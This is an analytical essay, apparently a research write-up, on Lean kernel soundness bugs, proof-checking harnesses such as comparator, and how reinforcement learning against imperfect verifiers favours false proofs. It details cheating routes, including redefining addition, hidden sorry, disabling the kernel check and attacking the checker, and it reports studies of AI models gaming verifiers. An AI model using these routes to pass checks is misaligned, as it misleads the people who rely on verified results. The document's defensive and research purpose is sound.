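The Lean kernel's procedure for checking whether two terms are equal is allowed to miss some equalities, but it must give the same result each time it makes the same comparison. A carefully ordered series of comparisons broke this requirement. The kernel then generated a rule for an inductive type that did not behave as the rule's stated type required, which made it possible to prove False. Selsam reported the bug using OpenAI's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits for it. Lean's developers fixed it by making the kernel store only the exact pairs it had compared.

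Another bug affected the kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must prevent users from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise a user could take 0 from one proof and 1 from another and conclude that 0 = 1. When the kernel could not determine an expression's type, it treated the expression as a non-proposition instead of reporting an error, which allowed data to be extracted from proofs. It now reports the error.

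Nanoda's verdicts on some of these bugs were:

| Fault in Lean's kernel | Known role of AI | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters | Assisted Kumar | Yes, in an older version with its own bug |
| Unreliable equality results | OpenAI's models helped find it, and an agent wrote two exploits | No |
| Faulty test for propositions | OpenAI's models generated an exploit | Yes |
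| Memory corruption after a counter overflowed | None reported | No |

The faulty test for propositions is more worrying for users of nanoda than the Collatz case. Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture needed two unrelated bugs, one of which nanoda had already fixed, but the faulty test let a single false proof past both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected that proof.

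### No known case of a prover seeking reward

Most of these discoveries came from people who used AI to look for bugs or who tested Lean themselves. So did Trail of Bits' Fermat "proof", whose fault was outside the kernel.

No published account describes a prover exploiting a kernel fault to gain reward. The closest known case is DeepSeek's, where the model needed only ordinary tactics to exploit a fault in the front end. The Collatz bug would be much harder to hit by chance, because a prover would have to write a metaprogram that bypassed the front end. An agent with time to experiment and permission to run its own code could write one more easily.

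It is unclear whether all the bugs OpenAI reported were found by deliberate search. The first group clearly was, since Selsam was using a security model to help Lean's developers. For the bugs fixed on 21 August, the release note says only that Selsam used internal models. One formal-methods researcher has suggested that some of the bugs OpenAI reported may have turned up during reward hacking, but offers no evidence.

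### Hales on Lean's reliability

Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and later led the project that formalized the proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values mathematics chiefly for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. The formal proof took about 20 years of human labor and was roughly 500,000 lines long. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 26 times as long, and the AI generated it in 11 days.

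Hales is fairly reassuring about the underlying theory. He cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and a dialect of that type theory back into set theory with some strong extra axioms. A contradiction in that dialect would produce one in the strengthened set theory, and that would greatly surprise most mathematicians. But Werner's result is about the logic, so it doesn't rule out programming mistakes like those of the summer.

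Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese article about Hales's essay and the mathematician Terence Tao, reports that their deeper worry is that people will lose the ability to judge proofs independently. If AI writes and checks proofs in bulk, mathematicians may no longer understand why a theorem holds or know whether to trust the software that checked it. Fixing kernel bugs would make that software more trustworthy, but it wouldn't help mathematicians understand the theorems.

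The Xena post argues that Lean code is still important evidence after the summer's bugs, though not a guarantee of correctness. It says AI-generated code needs further tests before it can be relied on as evidence, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on OpenAI's 722 papers. This seems about right. The known kernel bugs required unusual constructions, and developers fixed them quickly once they were reported, but a reader who has not rechecked an AI-written proof with current tools cannot assume that it does not depend on one.

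### A bet on the next false proof

The researcher who raised the possibility of reward hacking has bet $256 against a Lean metaprogrammer that a more convincing false proof will appear within a year. For the researcher to win, all of the following must happen:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
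- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a bug in Lean.

The researcher expects AI companies to train models heavily on Lean, because it provides automatic rewards, and expects that training to produce models that cheat. The researcher also expects models to get better at hiding their cheating, while human reviewers do not get much better at finding it. The researcher, who also has a background in computer security, points out that attacks can exploit even the physical behavior of memory chips, which no proof about the software would rule out.

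The metaprogrammer agrees that more soundness bugs will turn up and that some models will probably exploit them, but doubts that an exploit could go undetected for two days once experts were examining it. Lean's metaprogramming lets investigators inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit that the kernel accepts will tend to look odd in some of them, as the bad Collatz definition does in ordinary source code. Comparator also exports a proof as plain data, which experts can examine without running the submission's code. The metaprogrammer worries most about a small exploit hidden in an enormous project, since models can now produce 100 million lines of Lean.

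The Collatz disproof is only weak evidence for either side, because the three days between its publication and Gopinathan's report do not show how long experts needed once they started looking. The metaprogrammer's side has the better argument about kernel exploits, because investigators can test a suspicious definition in isolation. But the bet also covers misstated theorems, which the metaprogrammer admits to having thought about less. An error like the one in Erdős Problem 124 could easily take more than two days to find if the statement were longer and the proof looked suitably difficult.

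## Harness designs and what each one stops

The bet uses comparator as its standard because comparator combines checks that many harnesses leave out. The easiest way to see what each check contributes is to add them one at a time and follow a single bad submission through them.

Suppose the reference statement is:

```
theorem target (a b : Nat) (h : a + b = 1) : a = b
```

This is false, because 1 + 0 = 1. It would be true if the plus sign meant multiplication, since two natural numbers whose product is 1 must both equal 1. The submission therefore redefines addition as multiplication, as in Rute's example. It then uses a lemma from a helper file to show that a × b = 1 implies a = b. The lemma's only proof is `apply?`, whose search fails and leaves a hidden `sorry`. In a current version of Lean, both the lemma and the theorem reach the kernel, which accepts them because `sorryAx` stands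 in for the missing proof.

### Error messages and banned words

A harness that compiles the main file and checks for errors accepts this submission. Lean prints its `sorry` warning for the lemma, which is in another file, and not for the theorem that cites it. Treating warnings as errors in every file would catch the gap, but this rule works only if the front end reports every gap, which it failed to do for DeepSeek's false proofs. The rule also doesn't catch the redefined plus sign, because declaring a new instance is ordinary Lean and produces no message.

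The Lean Language Reference says a clean build is good enough for everyday work. A clean build protects against forgotten gaps in proofs and buggy tactics, which are the main risks when the author is honest.

Many harnesses also ban certain words. Yao's harness rejects answers that contain `sorry`, its synonym `admit`, a new axiom, `unsafe`, or the `extern` tag, which hands a function's implementation to code outside Lean. Banning `sorry` does not stop the example, because the word never appears in the source, but banning `apply?` does. A word list stops only the spellings it includes, and any Lean file can define new ones.

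Hatfield (2026), in *zero-trust AI benchmark*, described a harness that banned 19 words, treated warnings as errors and checked `#print axioms`. Adomas Baliuka replied that the harness would miss some Lean code that only appears to prove a theorem. Hatfield acknowledged that it did not cover redefinitions and did not yet deserve the name "zero-trust", and planned to add comparator.

LeanParanoia, another checking tool, searches the source for phrases such as `local instance` and `local notation`, which often introduce redefinitions. This search would catch the redefined plus sign only if the submission used the word `local`, and an ordinary instance has the same effect on the theorem below it. The tool also checks axioms, looks for compiled code and replays the proof. Its main advantage is that it needs no reference file. According to Reservoir's *LeanParanoia*, a page in Lean's package index,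 the tool therefore cannot guarantee complete soundness, and users should check critical proofs with a tool that uses one.

### Axiom lists and replay in the kernel

`#print axioms target` lists `sorryAx` even when the unproved step is in a helper file, so a harness that allows only the three standard axioms rejects the submission.

If the model replaced `apply?` with a real proof that a × b = 1 implies a = b, the axiom list would be clean and the only remaining defect would be the redefined plus sign.

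The next layer, lean4checker, replays the compiled files. This catches theorems that some code added without a kernel check, as well as faults in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted. With the `--fresh` flag, it also rechecks the imported files. The replay protects, for example, against a debugging option that turns off the kernel check. Rute expected that a prover that discovered this option during reinforcement learning would quickly use it for everything, and that its developers would never release such a model.

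The repaired submission passes lean4checker because it contains a correct proof about multiplication. The original version would have passed too, since lean4checker sets no limit on axioms. It also doesn't check whether a submission proves the theorem the task required. Mario Carneiro, who develops lean4lean, pointed out in Rute's thread that a compiled file can be well formed because it is empty.

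### Comparing the theorem with a reference statement

To catch the redefinition, a harness has to compile the reference statement separately and compare it with the submission's compiled statement. The plus sign's hidden argument refers to Lean's own addition in the reference and to the new instance in the submission, so the compiled statements differ and the harness rejects the submission.

Rob Lewis's autograder treats two statements as the same if they are definitionally equal, meaning that Lean's computation rules can show they are equal. For example, 2 + 2 and 4 are definitionally equal, but a + b and a × b are not. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* notes that the tool can grade theorems and functions but not inductive types or structures. The autograder now uses comparator to confirm its verdicts.

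SafeVerify replays the submitted file through the kernel, then compares its theorems with those in the reference and checks their axioms. In May 2025, Rute asked whether anyone could break it, and Carneiro found that it accepted the submission's imports without checking them, so someone could cheat by putting unchecked declarations in a helper file. SafeVerify's developer had designed it for single files that import only trusted libraries, and suggested replaying any other imports as well.

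For programming tasks, SafeVerify's developer also banned `partial` and `unsafe` definitions, because a function that loops forever can have the required type without ever returning an answer. SafeVerify's page on Reservoir lists other features that the tool does not check, including the `implemented_by` tag. With that tag, a submission can prove facts about one function while the compiled program runs another.

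### How comparator works

Henrik Böving wrote comparator at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. It was originally meant for the AIMO competitions, in which language models solve mathematics problems on Kaggle. The user supplies a trusted challenge file, which states the theorems with `sorry` in place of their proofs, and the other party supplies a solution file. A settings file names the theorems to check and the axioms to allow.

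Reservoir's *Comparator* describes these steps:

1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change. A separate program then exports the compiled result as text, also in a sandbox.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It confirms that every definition used in the challenge's theorems is identical in the solution. This includes definitions used inside other definitions, and the basic ones that the kernel treats specially.
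4. It checks that the proofs use only the permitted axioms.
5. It passes the exported solution through the kernel.

The redefined plus sign fails at step 3. The version with the gap also fails at step 4, because sorryAx is not on the list.

Steps 1 and 2 guard against attacks on the checker itself. Building a Lean file can run any code the file contains, and that code could rewrite the challenge or tamper with the Lean installation. Lean also loads compiled files straight into memory and follows the pointers inside them, so a malformed file could take over the program that reads it. Comparator runs that program in a separate process, so an attacker who takes it over can only send false text, which still has to pass the remaining checks. In *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), a forum thread from before the release, Böving said the checking logic without these protections was 176 lines long.

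An earlier edition of The Lean Language Reference described comparator as using only Lean's official kernel. The current edition tells anyone checking a possibly malicious proof to add the flag `--paranoid`, which uses several independently written kernels. Lean now comes with five:

- the official kernel;
- con-leche and con-ron, two formally verified kernels written in Lean and Rust;
- lean4lean, which its developers have partly verified;
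- nanoda.

Every kernel has to accept the proof, so a fault in one of them is not enough for a false proof to pass. This would have stopped several of the summer's false proofs, but kernels can share a fault, as Lean's own kernel and lean4lean did. More kernels would not help with the plus sign redefined as multiplication, because the proof is valid under that definition.

### What the user of comparator still has to trust

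Comparator's guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings are correct, and nobody has tampered with them.
- Nobody has already compiled the solution, or any other untrusted file, where it could have altered the challenge.
- The sandbox works, and the user is not running comparator from an administrator account.
- Comparator and the exporter have no serious bugs.
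- No single false proof gets past all the kernels in use.
- Lean's logic is consistent.

The sandbox also relies on the operating system and hardware. Landrun, the sandbox program described on Reservoir, had a known weakness, and the recommended command includes a setting that blocks it until a fix arrives in Linux 7.1.

The rule against compiling the solution first is awkward in practice. Boris Alexeev, who formalizes Erdős problems with AI, said in *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025) that he normally works on a solution for a long time and compiles it many times before it is finished. Rute answered in December 2025 that people can compile their solutions freely as long as the challenge is stored somewhere safe and the final check happens on a fresh machine. He thought that even a check that broke the rule would be better than any alternative, because the attack it guards against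 was beyond the AI of the time. Since then, people have used models to find several faults in Lean's kernel, so a fresh machine now seems worth the trouble.

Comparator cannot fully check tasks in which the solver must supply a definition, because the definition may just restate the problem. In Reservoir's example, the solver must define a proposition, meant to be either True or False, and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Comparator accepts a solution that defines the proposition as the hypothesis itself. Every answer to a task of this kind needs a further check, possibly by a person.

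### Whether comparator would have stopped DeepSeek's false proofs

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but write that it does not address the `apply?` bug, which "operated below the tactic layer". This seems wrong for the false proofs in DeepSeek's case, because the bug stopped Lean from adding the theorem to the compiled file, where comparator looks for it. When Rute asked about this kind of failure in *FRO's new verifier*, Böving answered that comparator does not accept anything missing from the compiled file.

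SafeVerify and the autograder follow the same principle, and both rejected such proofs in practice. Comparator would almost certainly reject them too, because a missing theorem cannot match the reference. This conclusion rests on comparator's design, since nobody appears to have run it on DeepSeek's original proofs, and its releases are for much newer Lean versions than 4.9.

The remark is correct in a narrower sense, because comparator does not repair Lean's front end and protects only the results that somebody runs it on. If a developer used the front end's messages to assign rewards while training a prover, and used comparator only for the final benchmark, the published score would be right, but the prover would still have earned rewards for false proofs.

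### Why proof_wanted is safer than sorry

Later code can cite a benchmark theorem that ends in `sorry`, but not one declared with `proof_wanted`, because Lean checks the statement and then discards it. In Rute's thread, Carneiro objected to stating problems with `sorry` because that makes it "a bit too easy" to solve a problem by citing the benchmark's own copy.

A benchmark can get the same protection by writing the statement as a definition, such as one that defines `RiemannHypothesis` as a proposition. The definition names the proposition without claiming that it is true, and a solver must then prove a theorem whose type is `RiemannHypothesis`. Rute replied that developers do not usually train provers on theorems in this form.

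Ammanamanchi and colleagues add that `proof_wanted` never creates a proof, so it prevents the use of `native_decide`. That is true of the benchmark file, but a solver can still use `native_decide` in the submission, so the harness also needs an axiom check.

Comparator's challenge files use `sorry` because comparator needs a compiled theorem to compare with the solution. This is safe because comparator builds the two files separately, and a solution that somehow cited the unproved theorem would depend on `sorryAx`. A benchmark that stores its problems with `proof_wanted` would have to generate a version with `sorry` before using comparator.

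### Routes and defenses

Dafny and Verus do not produce a proof that a second kernel can recheck, so the harness has to examine the source instead. In the table, "source comparison" means parsing the returned file and comparing it with the original task, as DafnyPro's diff-checker and the tool lynette do.

| Route | Defense in Lean | Defense in Dafny and Verus |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gap | Axiom list | Reject any `assume`, `admit` or similar escape hatch that the task did not contain |
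| Added axiom | Axiom list | The same check, including lemmas without a proof and `external_body` |
| Required theorem or function missing | Look it up in the compiled file | Source comparison |
| Reliance on compiled code | Axiom list with no exception for `native_decide` | No direct equivalent, since users always trust the translator and solver |
| Proof check switched off or bypassed | lean4checker or comparator | Reject attributes that exclude code from verification |
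| Statement or contract changed | Compare the compiled statement with the reference | Source comparison |
| Definition or notation changed | Compare all definitions behind the statement | Source comparison that covers definitions |
| Executable code changed | Include the code in the reference | Source comparison that covers code |
| Submitted code attacks the checker | Sandboxed build and text export | Sandboxed build, if it runs submitted code |
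| Fault in the kernel or verifier | Updates and several kernels | Updates |
| Weak or contradictory specification | Human review, with provers looking for contradictions | Human review, with tests and attempts to satisfy the specification trivially |

The vericoding and TLA-Verus harnesses let the model fill only marked gaps. This blocks several of these exploits at once, but the harness still has to search the inserted text for escape hatches.

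### Computing time

In October 2025 Böving ran comparator on a proof of an Erdős problem. The check took 20 seconds on one processor core, including the time to recheck material from Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard, who had feared it would take an hour, found this acceptable for a final check. But Böving guessed that reinforcement learning would need each check to take about one second or less. Jannis Limperg explained in the same thread that expensive graphics processors sit idle while the harness checks each batch of proofs.

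DeepSeek's training checked 8,192 proofs per iteration. At 20 seconds per proof, the checks would take about 45 core-hours, or five and a half minutes on 500 cores. Rute observed that only proofs that compile need the slow check. If a tenth of the proofs compiled, the delay would fall to roughly half a minute. The delay matters less in expert iteration, because the developer can run comparator after the model has finished its attempts and before any of them become training data.

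Böving also described a shortcut that treats theorems from a trusted library as permitted axioms, so the kernel doesn't have to recheck their proofs. He didn't want this in the official tool because he thought "comparator accepted it" should have a single meaning, and a faster mode would make people ask which version had done the checking. Rute and Limperg still wanted a fast tool for training. Rute worried that without one, developers would unknowingly train provers to exploit the front end, for example by teaching a model to turn off the kernel check whenever the kernel rejects its proof. Niels Voss suggested a separate tool with a different name, which would satisfy most of the concerns on both sides.

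### Rejected proofs and version changes

Stricter checks also reject some good proofs. A ban on `native_decide` excludes proofs that use it for legitimate large computations, and a ban on `local instance` excludes proofs that declare local instances for ordinary reasons.

Comparing statements can also reject valid proofs. Thomas Zhu reported in Rute's thread on comparator that the team behind the prover Seed-Prover checked for errors, `sorry` warnings and extra axioms instead of using comparator or SafeVerify. For final results, the team also required the proved statement to be definitionally equal to the original, which rejected a few valid proofs. Adding the common line `open Classical` above a theorem can change a hidden argument in its statement, so that the two versions fail Lean's equality check. The team inspected these cases by hand and found no cheating. Comparator's test is stricter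 because it requires the two statements to be the same expression.

Harnesses can also lose good answers before they reach the checker. Yao's first harness, which followed the original vericoding one, read only the first block of code in each reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than one block in 53.9% of its replies, sometimes a draft followed by a correction, which the harness ignored.

Upgrading Lean to fix kernel bugs can also break old proofs. Lean 4.33.0 includes the fixes for two kernel bugs that could defeat comparator (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, 2026). It also changed how Lean compares types while it runs tactics, so a tactic in an old proof may no longer apply a lemma that it used before. A setting restores the old behavior, but somebody has to find the affected proofs. Staying on the previous version would avoid that work but leave the kernel bugs unfixed.

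An update can also change how a benchmark states its problems. When ProofNet came out, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set (a closed set with no isolated points), so the benchmark spelled the condition out. A later edition uses Mathlib's definition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that a mathematician would switch freely between the two versions, but in Lean somebody has to prove them equivalent first. A harness that compares statements would reject a proof of one version if the problem used the other.

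Comparator also had version problems. Comparator, the exporter and the project all had to use matching Lean versions, and in January 2026 James Hanson spent much of a day trying to run it before he succeeded with an earlier version. Kim Morrison then published a matching release and arranged for one to accompany each future Lean version. Axiom Math's *comparator*, part of the documentation for its cloud checking service, described comparator as slower and more thorough than the service's usual check, but at that time it worked only with Lean 4.21.0. Current Lean releases include comparator, the exporter and nanoda, which removes most of the work of matching versions.

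### What lean-eval uses

The benchmark lean-eval consists of hard theorems, most with known proofs, and it counts a problem as solved only if comparator accepts the solution. In the set-up described in Reservoir's *Lean Eval*, the challenge, the settings and a short file that connects the solver's theorem to the challenge are all trusted. The solver writes a separate submission file and any helper files. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda have to accept the proof, and bubblewrap provides the sandbox. Before starting comparator, the harness removes the solver's directories from the program search path, so a planted program cannot run in place of the real one.

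lean-eval supports two Lean versions, each with its own fixed version of Mathlib. Automated tests confirm that every problem compiles in both, but not that it means the same thing in both. In principle, two solvers could therefore prove slightly different theorems under the same name.

Some problems on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* leave definitions for the solver to fill in. One asks for a definition of the Jacobian of a curve, a geometric object used to study the curve. The solver must also prove the property that characterizes the Jacobian, which makes it much harder to pass with a trivial definition than in the Riemann hypothesis example.

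### Reviewing the statement

None of these checks can verify that the reference statement is the intended one. Hatfield's harness tested Gemini 3 Flash on 297 formal statements labeled as open problems and accepted one proof, which the model had found in 178 seconds. Hatfield announced it as a solution to a problem by the mathematician Ben Green, but withdrew the claim after Paul Lezeau pointed out that the statement was only a simple upper bound, already known in the literature and mislabeled as open. Comparator would have accepted the proof too, because it was a valid proof of the reference statement.

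lean-eval's organizers review new problems before adding them. This is harder for research that has no reference statement, such as a long AI-written project that ends in an impressive theorem. Rute wanted a tool that would extract a short challenge file from such a project for people to read. Böving warned that generating the trusted file from an untrusted source is an easy trap, since the file could inherit the very mistake that it is supposed to expose.

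Rute then suggested that a person restate the theorem independently and use the existing project to prove the new version. Comparator can check the result, and if the two statements differ in meaning, the proof will usually fail. This is practical when Mathlib already defines everything in the statement. For the classification of finite simple groups, the person would first have to write thousands of lines of definitions.

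## What optimizing against a proof checker selects for

Even if a harness rarely makes mistakes, most of the proofs it accepts on a benchmark's hardest problems can be false. Provers usually get many attempts at each problem, and only the attempts that pass count towards the score or are used to train the next model.

### Why false proofs gather on the hardest problems

Let h be the chance that one attempt at a problem is a valid proof, and e the chance that it is a false acceptance. An attempt passes with probability e + h, so the false share of accepted proofs is e/(e + h). The table uses invented numbers, with e = 0.001 throughout:

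| h | False share of accepted proofs | Valid proofs expected in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 205 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 10 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 91% | 0.1 |

DeepSeek allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem on PutnamBench. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%, in every row. In the top row, a false acceptance hardly matters because the prover has also found about 205 valid proofs. In the bottom row, about 68 out of 100 such problems would appear solved, but the prover would have a valid proof for only about 10.

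Sampling more attempts produces more accepted proofs but does not lower the share that are wrongly accepted. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about resampling programs until one passes a set of tests. They treated proof checkers as an exception, "oracle" verifiers that never accept a wrong answer. Apart from soundness bugs, a kernel fits that description when it checks a proof of a formal statement, but a whole harness does not. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic and manual grading of mathematical answers. Wrongly accepted answers were more common on harder benchmarks, and extra sampling did not close the gap between the two grades.

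In practice, e also varies from problem to problem. A prover that uses `apply?` only when stuck has a higher e on hard problems, which makes the concentration worse. The same formula covers weak specifications if e is the chance of satisfying the statement without solving the intended problem. For a badly weakened statement, e can be close to 1.

### How one accepted proof affects training

DeepSeek trained its provers with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Ren and colleagues sampled 32 proofs per theorem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each proof's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards that proof or away from it.

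If a share p of the group passes and rewards are 1 or 0, the average is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). An accepted proof then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives, and a rejected one has −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of 32:

| Proofs accepted | Advantage of each accepted proof | Advantage of each rejected proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 5.6 | −0.18 |
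| 16 | 1 | −1 |
| 32 | 0 | – |

If all 32 attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. If exactly one passes, its advantage is √31, about 5.6, whether or not the proof is valid, because the calculation uses only the harness's verdict. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026), however, describes rewards from proof assistants as "perfectly accurate".

A single false proof may not change the model much. According to *Goldilocks RL* (2026), the size of a problem's total update scales with √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.17 when one proof in 32 passes and 0.5 when half do. The update strongly reinforces the one accepted proof, but the problem contributes only about a third as much as one with 16 accepted proofs. Repeated false acceptances are a bigger risk. Suppose, with invented values, that each attempt has a probability e = 0.001 of being a falsely accepted proof and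 h = 0.0001 of being a valid one. An iteration of 256 problems would then include about eight with a false acceptance and less than one with a valid proof, so nearly everything the model learned from those problems would favor false proofs.

Ren and colleagues trained only on problems that their fine-tuned model could already solve, which should remove most problems with such a low h. This filter protects less if a developer uses the same faulty harness to decide which problems count as solvable, because problems with only false solutions would then stay in the training set. Expert iteration is more exposed because it concentrates on problems that earlier rounds failed to solve.

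Mroueh (2025) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GRPO with binary rewards raises the model's chance of success above its starting level. Success here means acceptance by the verifier, so the theorem does not determine how much of the gain comes from valid proofs.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) report in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training raises the total number of accepted answers but can also raise the share of them that are wrong. Correctness falls when the second effect outweighs the first. In one of their simulations, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

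They then trained a small language model to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers on test problems, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted the hint and had fine-tuned the model on data in which 30% of the answers were wrong but would pass the verifier. The experiment therefore shows how heavily a model can come to rely on a known loophole, but is weak evidence of how often a model would find one.

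Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record alone cannot reveal the problem. If a verifier gives identical verdicts in two cases, one where all the accepted answers are correct and one where some are wrong, the rewards and model updates follow the same pattern in both. A monitor with access only to these cannot tell the cases apart, so a developer needs other evidence of correctness. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust training, 95.2% of the test answers were correct. For Lean, an axiom list or a comparison with the reference statement could provide such evidence if the reward does not already depend on it.

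### Models that listed examples instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar problem in existing models. Each task describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only whether the answer labels these trains correctly, so an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name passes.

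To detect such shortcuts, the researchers renamed the trains and cars but left their colors and other properties alone. A real rule still gives the right labels after the renaming, while a list of the old names fails. They gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four tiers of difficulty. Their accuracy figures and shortcut counts imply these false shares among the answers that the original verifier accepted:

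| Difficulty | GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0% | 0% |
| Easy | Under 1% | 17% |
| Medium | 11% | 83% |
| Hard | 35% | 96% |

Shortcuts were concentrated in the harder tasks, as expected from e/(e + h). Across all models, only about 40 of roughly 500 shortcuts came from the easier half of the tasks. For GPT-5 nano, e also rose as h fell. From the basic to the hard tier, its genuine solutions fell from 99% of tasks to 3%, and its shortcuts rose from none to 184 of 250.

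More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. The share of hard tasks it solved properly also rose, from 8% to 23% to 44%. The full GPT-5 took only four shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, but one of them was a rule that named individual cars, which would be easier for a reader to miss than a plain list.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards, since the other models in their test took none. That comparison is fairly weak because the models differ in many other ways, the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models with this kind of training also took no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3, took 13.

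Their controlled experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the objects first. In the first run, the two verifiers' scores began to separate at around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. This is one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the reward.

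A list of names satisfies the study's test as written, so the flaw resembles a weak specification, like the Dafny postconditions that Tan's models exploited. The study did not use a proof assistant, and better proof checking would not have helped. The researchers fixed the test by requiring more of the answer.

### Tree search with Lean as the reward

Selection can bring false proofs into a prover's results even without further training. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (August 2026) tests a search method on provers with fixed weights. The search builds a tree of proof plans in English. In each of four rounds, it picks a promising plan, adds four possible next steps, and has the prover write complete Lean proofs for each. The reward combines the share of these proofs that compile with a language model's rating, and plans with higher rewards get more attempts later. A false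 proof that compiles therefore directs the search back to the plan that produced it.

The researchers' audit with `#print axioms` removed a large part of the PutnamBench score for DeepSeek's 7B model:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems accepted | Left after the audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Independent sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
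| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

All the removed proofs depended on `sorryAx`. With independent sampling, four times as many attempts added five accepted problems, but only one of them remained after the audit. Each row comes from a single run, so the exact numbers could easily change.

Tree search produced more false proofs and more valid ones than independent sampling. The false share was 41% with 32 attempts, compared with 31% for independent sampling, and 43% with 128 attempts, compared with 44%. This is weak evidence that search favors loopholes. The researchers do not attribute the counts to search, but suggest that it may amplify a tendency the prover already had, which seems likely given DeepSeek's earlier training.

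The 8B version of Goedel-Prover-V2 was tested on the same problems with the same harness. It solved 26 problems with 32 search attempts and 36 with 128, and the audit removed none of these solutions. So e depends on the prover as well as the harness.

Hard problems do not always lead models to write false proofs. On a set of 200 graduate-level physics problems, DeepSeek's model wrote the suspicious pattern for only one problem, and none of the attempts containing it compiled. The researchers think the model did not know the subject's Lean definitions well enough to write the code around the loophole.

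### How much the valid proofs count against the worry

Most published proofs that have been audited are valid. ProofGate's audit found no false proofs among 635, but all of them came from miniF2F, where provers already solve most problems and the formula predicts few false acceptances. The tree-search audit also removed no proofs on miniF2F, even for DeepSeek's 7B model, which had many false proofs on PutnamBench. Finding no false proofs on an easy benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a prover will produce none on a harder one.

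Goedel-Prover's PutnamBench result is stronger evidence on the other side. It sampled 128 proof attempts for each of 659 problems, 84,352 in all, and no accepted proof contained a hidden `sorry`. If the attempts were independent, the rate of false acceptance through a hidden `sorry` would probably be below one in 28,000. However, attempts at the same problem are not really independent, and the audit looked only for `sorryAx`. The experiment on translating English into Lean also found no systematic gaming, though it did not reward compilation.

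Training on a faulty checker does not always make false acceptances more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python programming tasks. One version earned rewards for passing the tasks' original tests, about three each, and the other for passing about 105 automatically generated tests. Zhang fixed the main analysis before collecting the data and trained each version five times, for 400 steps per run.

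The original tests rewarded many wrong programs, but their share stayed level from the first few steps onward. The untrained model wrote the same wrong programs. The model trained with the stronger tests finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead on new tasks. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, and the share stayed flat in one and fell in the other. He therefore interprets the false acceptances as a sign that training selected mistakes the models already made, rather than teaching them to exploit the tests.

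Zhang's results may differ from Helff and colleagues' because of how widely a single trick worked in each experiment. The wrong Python programs were mostly real attempts that failed in different ways, so rewarding one taught the model little about the next task. Listing the eastbound trains, by contrast, works on every train puzzle. `apply?` with a stray universe level could similarly close almost any goal in Lean 4.9, so training is likely to spread it. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and Zhang's models were too small to show what a stronger model would do.

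### Whether repairs converge

In May 2025, soon after the DeepSeek discovery, GasStationManager argued on the Lean forum that better checking might not be enough, because a model that explored enough would find any flaw in the checker and learn from its rewards to use it. Developers would then be stuck in "a constant arms race". Jason Rute questioned this, replying that if the community did things properly, only a small amount of heavily inspected code would be open to attack, and people could strengthen it further with other checkers and a formally verified kernel. He expected these problems to become rare unless a model found something ingenious, such as a true kernel bug.

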